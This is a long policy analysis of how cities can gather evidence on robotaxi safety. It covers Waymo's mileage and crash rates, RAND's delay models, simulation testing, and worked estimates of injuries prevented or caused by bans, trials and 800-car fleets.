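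Making the test longer would help, but a rule allowing no injury crashes would fail too many safe cars. Under the formula, a car would have to drive about 800,000 miles without one. Even a car with Waymo's record would fail about 40 percent of the time, often because someone else ran into it. A better rule might allow up to two injury crashes in 1.7 million miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would pass only about 5 percent of the time, and one with Waymo's record about 90 percent.

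The permitted fleet would have produced much more evidence than the test. Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and Oh reported that the company had more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. Together, these figures imply about 69,000 miles per car a year, or 190 a day. Because the fleet grew between those dates, the June figure may have been closer to 54,000 miles a year. But FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives 6 million miles a week and 4,488 cars for late November, which works out to almost 70,000.

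At an average of 69,000 miles per car, the 200 cars the bill allowed each company would drive about 14 million miles a year. The average accounts for cars that are charging or being repaired, because it is Waymo's total mileage divided by the number of cars it owns.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Share covered by the 75,000-mile test | Time for a 200-car fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
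| Injury crash | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 9% | 3 weeks |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 0.5% | 1 year |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 0.03% | 20 years |

Even using the Insurance Institute's rate for fatal crashes in cities, the last row would take about ten years. Four companies running the 800 cars allowed citywide would together drive four times as far, but a regulator couldn't simply add their miles together, because each company would use its own software.

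Frequent events, such as minor collisions, can provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating any rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. At the same rate, a 200-car fleet would have about 84 a year, almost enough to estimate its collision rate that precisely. But a city couldn't assume that a fleet with few minor collisions would also cause few deaths.

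Rogers describes two provisions of the D.C. bill that would have made the data collected under it more useful. One would have required companies to spread their cars across all eight wards according to demand, so the data would have covered more than downtown. The other would have let the District stop a company immediately if its cars became an imminent threat, which matters when the entry test is so short. But the bill's fixed cap did not fit well with Kalra and Paddock's recommendation of pilot programs with scheduled reviews, in which a government changes the rules as it learns from the results.

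Waymo could cite its record elsewhere as evidence on serious injuries, but a company whose first large fleet was in Washington would need much longer under the cap to gather enough evidence.

### How a human on board hides the result

When a safety operator takes over, nobody finds out what the car would have done. The operator may have prevented a death or interrupted a car that was about to brake anyway. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyze these cases afterwards, as Waymo did with its early Phoenix test fleet.

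Suppose a supervised fleet drives a million miles with one injury crash and 100 takeovers. If one of those takeovers prevented an injury crash, the software alone would have had two, which is better than the human benchmark of 3.8. If five did, it would have had six, which is much worse. The driving record is the same in either case, so the regulator would have to rely on the company's simulations to decide between them.

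A rule requiring a human on board does less damage to the driving data when the car's mistake is easy to see. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo can still test its repair on those freeways with safety operators. If a car starts to enter a closed lane, the mistake is still visible even when the operator intervenes to prevent a crash.

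The formula works for such mistakes too. If the cars encountered closed lanes about 300 times and never tried to enter one, that would show with 95 percent confidence that they make this mistake less than 1 percent of the time. The encounters would have to include enough different layouts, and Waymo would have to count every attempt an operator stopped. This would take far less driving than finding out whether fewer people got hurt.

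A person on board also hides the problems that remote staff would otherwise have to solve. If operators in the cars had handled the dark traffic signals during San Francisco's outage, for example, the backlog of requests to remote staff would not have formed.

A permanent monitor rule like the one Minneapolis proposed would therefore prevent the city from collecting the best evidence on whether to lift it. Minneapolis could use results from other cities, but it couldn't measure driverless service on its own streets in winter. An exception for a small driverless trial would let it collect that data while keeping the rule for everyone else. New York's testing program also can't produce data on driverless service.

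Supervised miles are still useful for improving the software. The car's cameras and other sensors record local streets, and each takeover marks a moment when a trained operator thought the software was wrong. Engineers can replay that moment, compare the operator's choice with the software's plan and add similar cases to later tests. A rule that allows only supervised driving therefore limits a company's ability to prove its software is safe more than its ability to improve it.

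### What software gains from more driving

Engineers can train driving software by imitation. They give a model recordings of human drivers, from which it learns to predict what a person would do next. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such models are "quite data hungry" and become reliable in unfamiliar situations only with much larger and more varied datasets. With too little data, small errors build on each other. A model that drifts a foot to the left may end up where few recorded drivers were, so its next decision is worse.

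This supports the argument that more driving makes the cars better. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) went further and argued that putting imperfect cars on the road would improve the technology faster. But not every closed city necessarily slows progress much. If variety matters, another million miles in Phoenix probably teaches Waymo less than the first million in Manhattan would. There is no public estimate of how much either would improve its cars.

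A person can also collect these recordings by driving an ordinary car with cameras and lidar around Boston. Waymo has mapped streets there with human drivers, and Wang's study used nuPlan, a public dataset that includes recordings of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

Under British Columbia's ban, Waymo could not map Vancouver with one of its robotaxis, even with a person driving, but it could use an ordinary car with the same sensors. Tesla's customers can use supervised driving software in the province, so the ban restricts Waymo's data collection much more than Tesla's.

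### Learning a city from its map

Wang and colleagues tested whether software could learn to drive in a new city without any recordings of people driving there. They started with a model that had learned from human driving in Boston, then built a simulator of Singapore from its lane maps, speed limits and typical traffic density. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so the model had to learn to drive on the other side of the road.

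Copies of the model drove all the cars in the simulator and learned by trial and error. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost three-quarters of a point for hitting something or leaving the road. The method also penalized the model for straying too far from the human driving style it had learned in Boston. Without that penalty and the human recordings it relied on, cars reached their destinations but moved less naturally.

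The researchers then tested each version on nine-second traffic scenes from Singapore. A higher "realism" score means that the version drove more like human drivers.

| Model | Reached its destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human driving in Boston | 42% | 0.68 |
| Trained on 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore | 55% | 0.70 |
| Trained in Boston, then practiced on Singapore's map | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |

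Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. They left it in 36 percent of the scenes before the extra training and in about 1 percent afterwards. Training in a simulated Boston helped much less, so the local map was important. Adding Singapore recordings to the training helped only modestly more. The method also worked in the other direction. A model from Singapore failed in 63 percent of Boston scenes at first and in 14 percent after training on Boston's map.

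This suggests that a company barred from testing in Boston could still prepare much of its software for the city's streets. But the simulator gave the cars the exact position of everything around them, so it didn't test whether a camera can detect a lane marking under snow. Even after the extra training, cars collided in about 0.7 percent of the Singapore scenes, or roughly once every 20 minutes of simulated driving, which is far too often for public streets.

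Wang and colleagues say the method is not evidence that software is ready for the road. They also say maps may omit parking areas and can't capture local driving customs or rare events. Wang has a grant from Waymo, which would benefit from needing less local testing, but the comparison with Singapore recordings makes the result more convincing.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation can also reduce the driving needed to estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that imitates ordinary traffic using data from real roads, then makes dangerous events more common, such as a pedestrian stepping out suddenly, a cyclist swerving or a driver failing to yield. Because the increase in each event's probability is known, the software can adjust the results to estimate how often crashes would happen in normal traffic.

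Sun and colleagues say this makes crash-rate estimation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In principle, 275 million miles of road testing could shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 simulated miles, which a company could run quickly enough to repeat for every software update. The simulator can also create construction zones of different sizes, from a partial lane closure to a fully blocked road.

The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated traffic. If the simulator's pedestrians behave as they do in Phoenix, the results may be wrong for Manhattan, where people cross between stopped cars. Engineers also have to decide which dangerous events to include and how common each one is in real life. If a ban keeps self-driving cars out of a city, engineers can still observe its pedestrians but can't learn how those pedestrians react to an empty car.

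A regulator could check a company's simulator against a small driverless trial. Before the trial, the company would use the simulator to predict the number of minor collisions, abrupt stops and requests for remote help. If the simulator was badly wrong about these common events, the regulator would have little reason to trust its estimate of deaths. A 200-car fleet could provide enough data for this check long before it provided enough to measure the death rate directly.

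### Growth without New York and Boston

Waymo has kept accumulating miles even though some cities are closed to it. Its total more than doubled in nine months while New York and Boston had no driverless service. The total was 127 million at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June 2026. By late October, Alphabet's chief executive said it had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

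In July 2025, Carrier Management (2025) put Waymo's weekly mileage at more than 2 million, and it has roughly tripled since. This growth shows that a company can gather a lot of evidence about injuries, including serious ones, without access to two of the country's best-known cities. It also weakens the claim that New York's law has kept the technology from developing.

But the growth doesn't prove that the restrictions had no effect. Measuring their effect would require knowing how far Waymo would have driven if New York had been open. The total might have been the same, with more of the miles in Manhattan and fewer in Phoenix, or it might have been higher, if the prospect of New York had persuaded Waymo's investors to pay for more cars. New York was one of 21 cities that Waymo listed as "Up Next", according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

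The loss of New York's test program removed very few miles of driving. If its eight cars had each driven 69,000 miles a year, they would have covered about 550,000 miles annually, around a quarter of a percent of the rate at which Waymo was driving nationally in June. A driverless service with 1,000 cars would have produced much more data, but the city never had one.

### Where the cars go instead

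When a city stays closed to self-driving cars, a company can often use the same cars elsewhere. Trucking companies similarly built up their driverless operations in Texas while California excluded heavy vehicles. It's less clear that bans have moved Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo's growth in Los Angeles, for example, doesn't show that the cars there would otherwise have gone to Boston.

Waymo loses few miles by being kept out of a city while it has too few cars for the cities open to it, but that shortage may be easing. Hubbard found that Waymo's rides in California fell by 3 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent. Waymo may have had more cars than riders needed over the summer. Hubbard also suggests that it was preparing to serve new areas, or that the freeway pause had left cars in inconvenient places.

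Waymo has raised $5 billion toward its planned fleet of 20,000 cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). At 69,000 miles per car each year, the fleet would drive about 1.4 billion miles annually and cover RAND's figure of 275 million miles about every ten weeks. If the cities that allow self-driving cars can't use that many, bans elsewhere will reduce the number of miles Waymo drives as well as their variety. Deaths would still be so rare that a small improvement on human drivers' death rate would take years to prove, but a large one would show up quickly.

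### What a closed city fails to learn

Driving in Phoenix provides little data on Boston's snow, or on whether Boston drivers treat a cautious robotaxi differently. Waymo can study snow in Denver, where it has dozens of cars, and in Minneapolis with people at the wheel. It can learn some of what it needs to know about winter in those cities, but not whether a snowbank on a particular Boston street leaves enough room for a fire engine.

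Jang also estimated how the crash forecast for Boston would change after the first million driverless miles there, which about 15 cars could drive in a year. The forecast started at 1.18 reported crashes per million miles. It would fall to 0.55 if the cars had no crashes and rise to 2.19 if they had three. The starting forecast is doubtful, but the size of these changes shows that a city could learn a lot from a modest amount of local driving.

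A trial that size would still provide little evidence about serious injuries. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had none about 30 percent of the time.

### Smaller companies

A closed market hurts a new company more than it hurts Waymo. If Waymo can't operate in Boston, it can still collect driving data in 15 other metropolitan areas. A startup based in Boston might have to move its tests, its engineers or both before it had any driving record. In 2017, for example, the software company nuTonomy was developing a self-driving car near its Boston offices.

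Mileage requirements can widen that gap. A company with 100 cars, each driving as many miles as a Waymo, would need about two years to reach 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, and 40 years to reach 275 million without a death. Waymo can point to the miles it has already driven, so a city that demands a long record may have only one company to choose from. InsideEVs reports that Zoox and Tesla have been expanding more slowly than Waymo.

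A city could give newcomers more ways to meet the safety standard rather than lower it, since a lower standard would expose people to more risk. These could include a small driverless trial with a preset limit on crashes and a simulator check that every applicant has to pass. The city could also share maps of construction zones, school-bus recordings and the locations of fire stations, which no company should have to collect for itself. This data would help newcomers prepare for the city and give the city a common set of tests for every company, including Waymo.

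## What a delay costs or saves in injuries

A city that keeps robotaxis out for a year avoids the crashes they would have had. But it also keeps the crashes of the human drivers they would have replaced. To find out whether the ban costs or saves injuries, one can estimate how many crashes the fleet would have prevented:

crashes prevented = robotaxi miles × (share replacing human driving × human crash rate − robotaxi crash rate)

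A positive result means the ban leads to more injuries, and a negative one means fewer. People who say that delay leads to more deaths usually assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile a person would have driven, which is the case most favorable to their argument.

### RAND's 2017 model

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017 by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. They compared letting consumers use self-driving cars once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. They did this for 500 possible futures, two of which RAND describes in detail.

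| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10 percent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80 percent of U.S. miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting 20 years therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the later cars faster. Early release saved more lives under "nearly all conditions" in the short term and under all conditions in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

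The long-term result depends heavily on the assumptions. Every self-driving car in the comparison is safer than a human driver from the day it goes on sale, so an earlier start saves lives unless the cars add a lot of driving or early release slows later progress. Kalra and Groves thought early release would speed up progress, because the cars would learn from more miles. They found that waiting could lead to few or no additional deaths if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they considered that implausible. They also stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve, so the user has to supply both.

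Something close to the implausible case has since happened. Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020, and Waymo's fleet stayed small for years, yet its cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles. RAND modeled deaths on all roads, while Waymo's figure covers injuries on city streets, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But Waymo already meets the 75 percent standard for injuries, so its cars could operate under both the permissive policy and the milder of the two strict ones. RAND's comparison is now more relevant to newer companies whose cars may be only slightly better than human drivers.

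A city's ban also differs from the national delay in RAND's model, which holds back the whole technology. If Boston waits three years, it loses three years of benefits, but Waymo keeps improving elsewhere and can then arrive with a mature system and hundreds of cars.

RAND paid for the study with donations and its own income. Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company he had co-founded, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

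### Later estimates and who paid for them

Trauma researchers in Toronto forecast in *JAMA Surgery* that self-driving cars could prevent between 67,000 and just over 1 million injuries in the United States over a decade (Byford, *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*). Canadian brain-research funds paid for the study. The low estimate assumes the cars drive 1 percent of all miles and halve the risk of injury. The high estimate assumes they reach 10 percent of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80 percent, a figure the researchers took from Waymo's data.

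The high estimate is about 16 times the low one, mostly because it is based on ten times as many miles. The cars' greater safety accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. In *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, Howe reports that lead author Armaan Malhotra was surprised by how sensitive the results were to adoption.

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so even the low scenario of 1 percent would take about 460,000 robotaxis, each driving as far as a Waymo does now. The Boston Consulting Group expects 350,000 by 2035. Privately owned self-driving cars could make up the difference, but none are on sale yet. The study also found that in all its scenarios, the number of injuries stayed within the range of uncertainty in the forecast without self-driving cars.

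The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition, published estimates for California and New York. Harger (2024) wrote the California report, *AVs in California Could Have Saved Up to 1,300 Lives*, while the legislature was considering a bill to let cities ban self-driving cars. The report says that self-driving cars are 6.8 times less likely than human drivers to be in an injury crash. *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York* (Goldin, 2024) estimates that if 1.3 percent of cars had been self-driving, they would have saved about 100 lives in California over three years and more than 50 in New York over five.

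Goldin's California figure conflicts with Farrah's Senate testimony, which put the lives saved at 411 for the same 1.3 percent. Goldin's figure fits better with the roughly 1,300 lives saved at 13 percent, and 411 may belong to the study's middle scenario. If so, the study probably assumed that lives saved rise in proportion to the number of self-driving cars, not that these cars replace the most dangerous drivers first.

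The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website by advocates of self-driving cars, estimates that the cars could prevent about 4 deaths a year in Washington. The advocates multiply the city's 52 road deaths in 2024 by an 85 percent reduction and a 10 percent share of miles. The same method gives about 2 for 2025, when they list 25 deaths. They acknowledge that they are extrapolating from injury crashes to deaths.

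The 10 percent share is hard to reconcile with another argument for the cars. In its *Testimony on Washington DC’s Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* (2026), the Institute for Progress told the D.C. Council that even 2,400 robotaxis would make up less than 0.5 percent of cars in the District at midday, so they would hardly add to congestion. Even if each drove six times as far as an ordinary car, they would cover only about 3 percent of the miles, which is too few to save four lives a year.

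### A worked case: 800 robotaxis

The failed D.C. bill would have allowed 800 robotaxis citywide. If each drove 69,000 miles a year, together they would drive about 55 million. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 11.6 over that distance. At Waymo's rate of 0.01, the robotaxis would have about 0.6. If every mile replaced a human-driven one, the fleet would prevent about 11 serious-injury crashes a year.

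If only half the robotaxis' miles replaced human driving, they would avoid 5.8 crashes by human drivers but have 0.6 of their own, so they would prevent about 5. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of crash, using both Waymo's benchmark for human drivers and the Insurance Institute's lower one.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers, 55 million miles | Robotaxis at Waymo's rate | Prevented if all miles replace human driving | Prevented if half do |
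|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 11.6 | 0.6 | 11 | 5 |
| Any injury, Waymo's benchmark | 207 | 37 | 170 | 67 |
| Any injury, Insurance Institute's benchmark | 82 | 37 | 45 | 4 |
| Fatal | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The third row probably understates the benefit, because the Institute's benchmark omits unreported injuries. Still, the row shows that if half the miles are additional, the benefit depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

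The last row has the weakest evidence. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by early 2026, though the company wasn't directly responsible for either. The table assumes there were no more through June. A third would raise the fleet's expected number to 0.6 and eliminate the benefit in the last column. For a fleet this size, there is good evidence that delay leads to more serious injuries, but much weaker evidence that it leads to more deaths.

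### Which miles replace human driving

Assuming that half of Waymo's miles replace human driving is a reasonable starting point, because nearly half of its California miles have no rider, up from 44 percent in September 2025, according to Planning Magazine. If a rider would otherwise have driven their own car, the trip replaces only the miles with the rider aboard. If they would have taken an Uber, it also replaces the miles the Uber driver would have driven without a passenger. If they would have taken a bus, it replaces no driving, because the bus still runs.

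Suppose the robotaxis drive 100 miles, 52 of them with riders. Without robotaxis, those riders would have covered 26 miles by Uber, 16 in their own cars and 10 by bus or on foot. If Uber drivers drive the same share of their miles empty as Waymo does, the robotaxis replace 50 miles of Uber driving and 16 of private driving. At that rate of 66 miles replaced per 100 driven, the 800 cars would prevent about 7 serious-injury crashes a year.

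Robotaxi trips that replace transit trips also add risk, because buses and trains are much safer than cars. Streetsblog cites an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that driving has about ten times the death rate of transit. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, points out, though, that robotaxis might serve people better than buses in places with few riders and long waits. If a city then canceled a nearly empty bus route, its buses would also drive fewer miles.

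Zipper shows how extra driving can cancel a safety benefit. If self-driving cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. This is a danger for a mediocre system, but much less so for Waymo. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars would still reduce serious injuries if only 6 percent of their miles replaced human driving, and injuries of all kinds if 20 percent did.

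Waymo's service would cause more crashes only if more than 80 percent of its own miles were additional to the driving that would have happened anyway. Waymo gets this wrong in its own favor, saying its service would have to increase overall driving by more than 80 percent. A few thousand cars could hardly do that, but a robotaxi service could plausibly add a lot of miles relative to its own size.

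The effect of a delay on injuries also depends on whether robotaxis replace ordinary drivers or professional ones. Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans tried to compare Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers, but they retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). A sound comparison would be very useful, since for-hire rides are probably among the first that robotaxis replace.

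### When a ban saves injuries

With software twice as dangerous as human drivers, the same 800 cars would have about 23 serious-injury crashes a year. That would be about 12 more than without the fleet, even if every mile they drove replaced a human-driven one.

| Operator's serious-injury crash rate | Effect if all miles replace human driving | Effect if half do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's measured rate | 11 fewer crashes | 5 fewer |
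| 10 percent below human drivers | 1 fewer | 5 more |
| Same as human drivers | No change | 6 more |
| Twice that of human drivers | 12 more | 17 more |

A ban on the most dangerous of these operators would therefore prevent 12 to 17 serious-injury crashes a year, more than a ban on Waymo would add.

The second row is relevant to RAND's advice. A car 10 percent safer than human drivers reduces injuries slightly if it replaces their driving mile for mile, but it makes the streets more dangerous if half its miles are additional. A robotaxi therefore has to be a good deal safer than a human driver before a city can be confident that a ban increases injuries. RAND's model can account for this, because the user can set how much extra driving the cars cause.

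### Backlash after a bad crash

Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash caused by even a fairly safe self-driving car "could grind the industry to a halt", and that this might lead to the most deaths. The RAND report suggests that allowing the cars at a "middle ground" between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect may save the most lives.

Suppose letting Waymo into a city a year early prevents 5 serious-injury crashes, but a bad crash in that year would lead the city to ban all robotaxis for the next five years. Without the ban, robotaxis would have prevented 25 serious-injury crashes over those five years. Starting early would then reduce the expected number of serious-injury crashes only if it raised the chance of such a ban by less than 20 percentage points.

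After Cruise's 2023 crash, California let Waymo continue, and public support in San Francisco rose over the next two years. This is only one case, and a city council that could only allow or ban all robotaxis might have banned them all. The risk of backlash is therefore partly a reason for a permit system that can punish one company without banning the others.

### The value of waiting for evidence

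A city can't look up the crash rate of a company without a record, so it has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose an operator is either as safe as Waymo or twice as dangerous as human drivers, and half its miles replace human driving. Admitting all 800 cars for a year would either prevent 5 serious-injury crashes or cause 17 more. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the fleet would cause about 6 more on average, so a ban would be better.

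A small trial would be better still. The city could admit 100 cars for three months, and they would drive about 1.7 million miles. They would have about one injury crash at Waymo's rate and about 13 at twice the human rate, so the city could easily tell which kind of operator it had. It could then admit the other 700 cars or remove the first 100.

| Policy for the first year | If the operator is as safe as Waymo | If it is twice as dangerous as human drivers | Average if equally likely |
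|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No change | No change | No change |
| All 800 cars at once | 5 fewer serious-injury crashes | 17 more | 6 more |
| 100 cars for three months, then decide | 4 fewer | 0.5 more | 2 fewer |

Admitting all 800 cars at once is better than the trial only if the city is at least 94 percent sure that the operator is as safe as Waymo. A city with ordinary streets and weather could reasonably be that sure about Waymo itself, but not about an unfamiliar company. Making Waymo go through the trial there would lead to about one extra serious-injury crash.

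The example makes the trial look a little too good, because a real operator might fall between the two extremes and take much longer to judge. It also assumes the city would leave a dangerous fleet of 800 on the road for a whole year. If the city could suspend the fleet after a month, it would risk much less by admitting it and have less reason to wait.

Waiting helps only if it produces evidence that could change the decision. A place with a ban has to rely on results from elsewhere, and as Waymo's record grows, another year of those results becomes less likely to change the decision about Waymo.

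### Safer streets by other means

Zipper argues that even if robotaxis reduce deaths, governments should ask whether other measures would do more for the money. He lists speed limiters in cars, protected bike lanes, roundabouts and traffic cameras. He also points out that Oslo and Helsinki, without robotaxis, have each gone a year with no pedestrian or cyclist deaths. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* adds street lighting and shorter distances between crosswalks.

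These measures are a good reason for a city not to rely mainly on robotaxis for safety, but they don't justify a ban, because a city can build a roundabout whether or not Waymo operates there. Zipper worries that officials who expect robotaxis to make streets safe may put off unpopular changes such as removing a traffic lane. That is plausible, but he gives no example of a city where it has happened.

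Safer streets would also leave fewer crashes for robotaxis to prevent. If a city halved its human drivers' rate of serious-injury crashes, 800 robotaxis would prevent about 2 such crashes a year instead of 5, assuming half their miles replaced human driving. Some alternatives to robotaxis are slow too. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told The New Republic that a new safety feature would probably take 25 years to reach the whole vehicle fleet, because people keep their cars so long.

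### The input that matters most

The estimate for a new operator depends most on its own crash rate, which determines whether a ban increases or reduces injuries. For Waymo, the estimate depends most on how much human driving its cars replace. In the 800-car case, making Waymo's cars twice as safe would prevent only about 0.3 more serious-injury crashes a year, while raising the share of their driving that replaces human driving from half to all would prevent about 6 more.

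The number of crashes prevented also depends on the human crash rate. If half their miles replaced human driving, 800 self-driving cars would prevent about 2 serious-injury crashes a year at Phoenix's rates and about 10 at San Francisco's. A city can estimate the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts. The share of miles that replace human driving is harder to estimate, because companies know how far their cars drive empty but not how their riders would otherwise have traveled.

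A city's total injuries won't show whether self-driving cars prevent injuries, either. The New Republic notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025 despite Waymo's growth there. Suppose Waymo drove 25 million miles in the city in 2025 and half of them replaced human driving. At the rates Waymo publishes for San Francisco, it would have prevented about 70 injury crashes. A total of 2,900 can easily change by that much by chance from one year to the next, so the figures neither confirm nor rule out a benefit of that size.

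It would be better to start by asking riders how they would have traveled without the robotaxi. A permit could require the app to ask a random sample of riders right after their trips. A thousand answers would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, not counting any error from people ignoring the question. The city would weight the answers by trip length and combine them with data on how far the company's cars drive empty and how far Uber and taxi drivers travel between fares.

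People don't always know what they would have done, so the city could check the answers with a staggered launch. It would randomly divide its neighborhoods into two groups and let the company serve one group six months before the other. If Uber trips fell in the first group while bus ridership held steady, the robotaxis would mostly be replacing human drivers. If bus ridership fell and traffic rose, many of the robotaxis' miles would add to total driving, and delaying the service would cause fewer extra injuries than the crash rates suggest.
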